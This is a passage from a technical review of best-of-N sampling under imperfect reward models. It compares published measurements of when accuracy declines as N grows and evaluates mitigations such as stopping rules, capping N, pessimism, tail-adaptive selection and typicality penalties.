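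| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

These results fit the earlier rule that a second answer helps only if correct answers outscore incorrect ones more than half the time. The four reward models below 50% do best at N = 1, and the two above it do best at N = 2. Only Eurus-7B shows a rise followed by a statistically clear fall. Large reward models can also peak this early, since the model with 340 billion parameters is among the six.

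The sign of a reward model's tail excess depends on which model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +13.0 points on programs by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The tail excess of the other five reward models also changed sign depending on the generator. Testing a reward model on one generator's answers may therefore reveal little about its performance on another's.

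The wrong programs with top scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to run without syntax errors, include a description of the function, and come with explanatory text. They were less likely to include examples or tests. Gui and colleagues don't claim that these features caused the high scores.

### Scoring answers without the question

In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. They scored the same answers in different formats, so any difference between the curves comes from the scoring.

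None of four reward models showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy when given the question along with the answer. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell 6.0 points by N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8).

| What Tulu-3 8B saw | Correct answer outscores incorrect one | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5, not clear |
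| Answer only | 58% | 4 | 6.0 |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 70% | 96 | 0.8, not clear |
| Another problem's question and answer | 61% | 16 | 1.0, not clear |

The clear decline disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, which suggests that withholding the problem from the scorer doesn't fully explain it. The answer-only format also presented the solution as if the user had written it, and this change of role probably contributed to the failure. A Skywork reward model based on Qwen3-4B kept improving up to N = 256 even with the answer alone.

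In the failing format, the 1% of answers that Tulu-3 8B scored highest were shorter than the rest and less likely to have a clearly marked final result, so it was not simply scoring long answers higher.

### How common is decline?

The two sets of measurements appear to conflict. Yano and colleagues describe overoptimization as frequent, while Gui and colleagues call failures in the upper tail rare. Yu and colleagues add a third set, using answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored by an older reward model, OASST. Besides the fall on GSM8K, they saw accuracy drop from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500 and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

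| Measurements | Largest N | Reward models | Tasks | Evidence of decline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yano and colleagues, single problems | 8,192 | Six | Mathematics, proofs, coding | Means and variances of scores | 71% should rise, then fall |
| Yano and colleagues, averages | 8,192 | Four of the six | The same | Average accuracy | Still rising |
| Gui and colleagues, public answers | 32 | Thirteen | Mathematics, knowledge, instructions, coding | Accuracy of the top four answers | Six of 65, all in coding |
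| Gui and colleagues, own answers | 256 | Four | MATH-500, GSM8K | Statistically clear fall in the average | None with the question shown |
| Yu and colleagues | 512 | Mainly OASST | GSM8K, MATH-500, BIG-Bench Hard | Peak minus final accuracy | Falls of 3.0 to 15.6 points |

Most of the conflict arises because the two teams measured different things. The 71% refers to individual problems and a predicted limit, whereas Gui and colleagues measured averages at observed values of N. The two teams' results agree where they measured similar things. With recent Skywork reward models and mathematical questions shown in full, average accuracy did not clearly fall up to N = 256 in one experiment, and in the other, over a wider mix of tasks, it was still rising at N = 8,192.

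The sampling budget explains some of the remaining difference. With 32 answers per prompt, a defect confined to the top 1% of scores hardly shows, so the 59 combinations without a negative tail could still decline at larger N. But the coding failures appeared at N = 1 or 2, so harm doesn't require a larger budget.

The reward model matters too, though perhaps less than the generator and the standard of proof. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues saw declines with every reward model they plotted, including a Skywork model with 1 billion parameters. Gui and colleagues used the same Skywork model on GSM8K with answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and accuracy fell by 0.7 points after N = 12, which is within the noise.

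Formatting may explain part of the largest declines. Yu and colleagues required the final answer in a set format, and one of their examples of a misleadingly high score is a long solution that is wrong and doesn't follow that format. An accuracy of 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard is far below what guessing would give, since many of the benchmark's questions offer only a few options. The reward model probably gave its highest scores to answers that the grading program couldn't parse.

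Existing data would allow a better test. One could split each problem's 10,000 stored answers in half, use the first half to identify problems whose accuracy falls with N, and plot their curves from the second half. A real decline would reappear in the second half, while one caused by a few wrong answers that happened to score highly would mostly disappear. Separate results for mathematics and coding would show whether coding accounts for most of the real declines. Determining the role of the reward model would require scoring the same pools with the thirteen older reward models.

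The answers in all these measurements come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not carry over to current ones. The variances suggest that wrong answers could be more likely to get the top score with stronger models. The variance of incorrect answers' scores was 0.9 to 1.9 times that of correct ones for Pythia-12B on MATH, depending on the reward model, and 1.3 to 3.5 times for the more capable Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the easier GSM8K. However, the low-side skew is also stronger in the Llama results, and a better model produces fewer wrong answers that could get the top score.

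### Stopping from the scores alone

Yano and colleagues turn their theory into a stopping rule that doesn't require known correct answers. As scores arrive for a prompt, the method fits a mixture of two normal distributions to them, treating the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones. If the lower-mean component has the wider spread, the method computes the crossover N and stops after drawing that many answers. It always draws at least 32.

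In the declining group, stopping recovered between 29% and 44% of the accuracy lost between N = 32 and N = 8,192. With the Allen Institute's reward model, for example, accuracy fell from 19.0% at N = 32 to 5.7% without stopping and 11.6% with it. Over all problems, at a planned budget of 8,192, stopping changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.7 percentage points and used 21% to 32% fewer samples.

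Drawing fewer answers to every prompt also saves samples, so the stopping rule should beat a fixed N that uses the same number of samples on average. At a planned budget of 512, it was barely better. With Skywork Qwen3-8B, the rule used about 403 samples per problem and reached 37.0%, the same accuracy that interpolating between the results for 256 and 512 gives for a fixed N of 403. At a budget of 8,192, the rule beat the equivalent fixed N by about one point with the Allen Institute's model and by 0.2 points or less with the three Skywork models.

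The method fails if the higher component doesn't represent the correct answers. If correct answers have the lower mean but the wider spread, accuracy recovers at large N, and stopping early prevents the recovery. This pattern occurred in 1.4% of problems. Requiring the two means to differ by at least one point would reduce that share to 0.4%, but it would also reduce the rule's coverage from 71% to 57% of all problems.

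Yano and colleagues also compared their mixture rule with five versions of a rule by Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025). At an average of 64 samples, three of the five versions did slightly better, with 32.3% against 32.2%. At 1,024 samples, the mixture rule reached 33.9% and the best of the five reached 32.2%.

### Choosing N from labelled answers

If correct answers are available for some prompts, there is no need to guess which component is which. Gui and colleagues split the prompts of each task into two halves. If the tail excess is negative in the first half, their rule caps N at the value that gave the best accuracy on that half. Otherwise it leaves N at 32. They then test the choice on the second half, and repeat with the halves swapped.

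In the six combinations with a negative tail, the cap improved accuracy by 9.2 points on average. In four of these, the best cap was N = 1, which means not using the reward model. Over all 65 combinations, the average gain was 0.85 points, because the cap rarely applied.

The tail excess was a good predictor of when a cap would help. Of the 130 halves, nine had a cap that clearly helped on the other half, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), here the chance that a case where the cap helped looks riskier than one where it didn't, was 0.983 for the tail excess. It was 0.972 for ordinary rank accuracy, the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, a difference within the noise. The AUC for the spread of the top scores was only 0.355.

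On these data, the usual measure of a reward model would have been enough to identify the failing ones, because they ranked answers poorly across the whole range. The tail excess would be more useful for a reward model that ranks answers well in general and poorly only at the top. Gui and colleagues produced such cases in simulation but found none among the 65 real combinations.

HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, also chooses N from labelled data, but it solves an equation instead of comparing a list of values. If we treat N as continuous and differentiate the formula for expected quality, the best N satisfies

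∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1/N + ln u) · N u^(N−1) du = 0

where Q is the calibration curve. In the earlier example with Q(u) = 0.3 + 0.5u − 0.6u^20, the solution is N = 3.87, and the best whole number is 4. A root is certain to be the best N only if Q has a single peak, since otherwise the equation may have several roots. The equation also needs an estimate of Q near the top, where labelled answers are scarce.

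The same approach can tune soft selection. Khalaf and colleagues report that tuning reduced overoptimization on mathematics, reasoning and preference tasks. Gui and colleagues tested a similar method that also converts scores to ranks but sets the degree of softness by trying eleven values on the labelled half. It gained 9.2 points on the six failing combinations, the same as the cap, and 0.68 points overall. Soft selection among all 32 answers therefore worked about as well as capping N.

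### Inference-time pessimism

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) changes the selection rule so that N needs no limit. The new rule, inference-time pessimism, maximises the average proxy reward minus a penalty on the χ² divergence from the original model. This divergence is the average squared ratio of an answer's new probability to its old probability, minus 1. It penalises large boosts to rare answers more heavily than KL divergence does.

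The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by an amount proportional to its score minus a cutoff, and never returns answers below the cutoff. As N grows, the distribution of chosen answers approaches this fixed distribution instead of moving further into the tail. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight 0.01, the cutoff is 0.8 and the average score of the chosen answers approaches 0.93, about the same as for best-of-14.

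Yu and colleagues describe the method as reliable but too conservative. They report that its accuracy doesn't fall as N grows, but that for most pairs of language model and reward model it struggles to beat best-of-N at the best N for that pair. This comparison favours best-of-N, because finding the best N requires labelled answers.

Pessimism also leveled off early in the tests in *Best-of-Tails*, but the formula given there has no cutoff. When scores are uniformly distributed, weights proportional to the score give an average of at most 2/3, however many answers the model draws, and best-of-2 already achieves that. If the tests used the formula as written, they made pessimism look weaker than it is.

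### Adapting to the tail of the scores

The method in *Best-of-Tails* decides separately for each prompt how cautious to be. It puts scores r on a scale from 0 to 1 and returns each of the N answers with probability proportional to

(1 + (α − 1) r/λ)^(1/(α − 1))

where λ sets the overall strength of selection. As α approaches 1, this becomes soft selection with weight e^(r/λ), and at α = 2 it is the linear weight 1 + r/λ. For λ = 0.1, an answer scoring 1 is 148 times as likely to win as one scoring 0.5 under soft selection, 2.9 times at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times at α = 2.

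To choose α, the method uses the Hill estimator on the top √N scores to estimate κ = 1/c, where x^c is again the chance of a score within x of the ceiling. Then

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is a fixed reference value. A large κ, which *Best-of-Tails* calls a heavy tail even though the scores are bounded, means that many answers crowd just below the ceiling, and the method becomes more cautious. A small κ means that high scores are rare, and it selects more aggressively.

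The tests used three language models and four reward models on GSM8K, MATH and part of MMLU (a set of multiple-choice questions), with N up to 1,024. As N grew, the accuracy of best-of-N and soft selection typically rose and then fell. The adaptive method reached higher accuracy than pessimism and avoided the decline. The pattern was the same on AlpacaFarm, where a separate reward model scored the responses.

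It is less clear that the tail estimate explains these results. In the tests, κ₀ was the median of κ over the prompts, so a prompt with the median κ gets α = 1.5 whatever the reward model's quality. A fixed α between the two extremes might do nearly as well. Crowding near the ceiling also doesn't by itself indicate error, because a good scorer may correctly give many good answers almost full marks. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-N can keep improving with a heavy-tailed distribution of scores if correct answers make up the tail. The estimate is also noisy. *Best-of-Tails* warns of high variance below 50 samples, and at N = 50 the estimator uses only seven scores.

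### Avoiding unusual answers

Yu and colleagues propose a penalty that applies to single answers instead of the whole distribution. It grows with a small network's error in predicting an answer's features. The table compares three ways to choose among answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, listing peak accuracy and then accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
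| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three tasks, although Yu and colleagues trained the network only on GSM8K prompts. Some decline remained. Their table shows accuracy on GSM8K falling 1.5 points from its peak, but they describe it as rising steadily with N.

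The penalty's performance on its own is more surprising. Choosing the most typical answer beat the reward model on every task, and beat the combination on two of the three. If correct formatting is typical of the model's answers, this method will favour it, so the large gain on BIG-Bench Hard may reflect readable answers more than better reasoning. The features also matter. At N = 512 and the same penalty strength, accuracy was 81.0% when the network learned to predict the reward model's features and 74.9% when it learned to predict the output of a random network.

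Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, measure how typical an answer is by counting. Their method keeps only the answers that occur often among the N samples and then returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Suppose the reward model's squared error, averaged over the model's answers, is at most ε². An answer with probability q contributes q times its own squared error to this average, so its error can't exceed

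ε/√q

With ε = 0.1, an answer that appears 4% of the time can have an error of at most 0.5. For an answer that appears once in 10,000 samples, the bound is 10, which has no effect on a scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-N is more likely to sample such rare answers as N grows, and the frequency requirement excludes them.

Di and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the expected loss of best-of-N relative to the best answer grows in proportion to ε√N until it levels off. With enough samples, the loss of their method stays below a multiple of ε/√q*, plus the error on the best answer, where q* is the probability of the best answer. They report that their method outperformed both majority voting and best-of-N on mathematics problems.

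Counting how often each answer appears works only when answers repeat, as final numbers do, so it wouldn't work for essays or long programs. It also loses the main benefit of large samples, which is finding correct answers that are rare. On a problem with a single-try success rate of 0.001, coverage at N = 3,000 is about 95%, but the correct answer appears only about three times on average and is likely to fall below any useful frequency threshold.
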